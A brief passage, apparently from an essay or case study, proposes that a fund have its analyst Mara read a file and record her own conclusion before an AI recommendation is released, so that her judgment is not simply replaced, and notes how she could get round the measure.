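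The fund could collect such drafts routinely by giving Mara the file first and releasing the recommendation only after she has saved a conclusion. This would reduce replacement as well as help to detect it, because the recommendation could no longer keep her from reading the file. It would not work if she saved the word "reject" after a minute to unlock the recommendation, or had another chatbot write the draft. In either case, the trustees would have to ask her to explain the pension debts herself.
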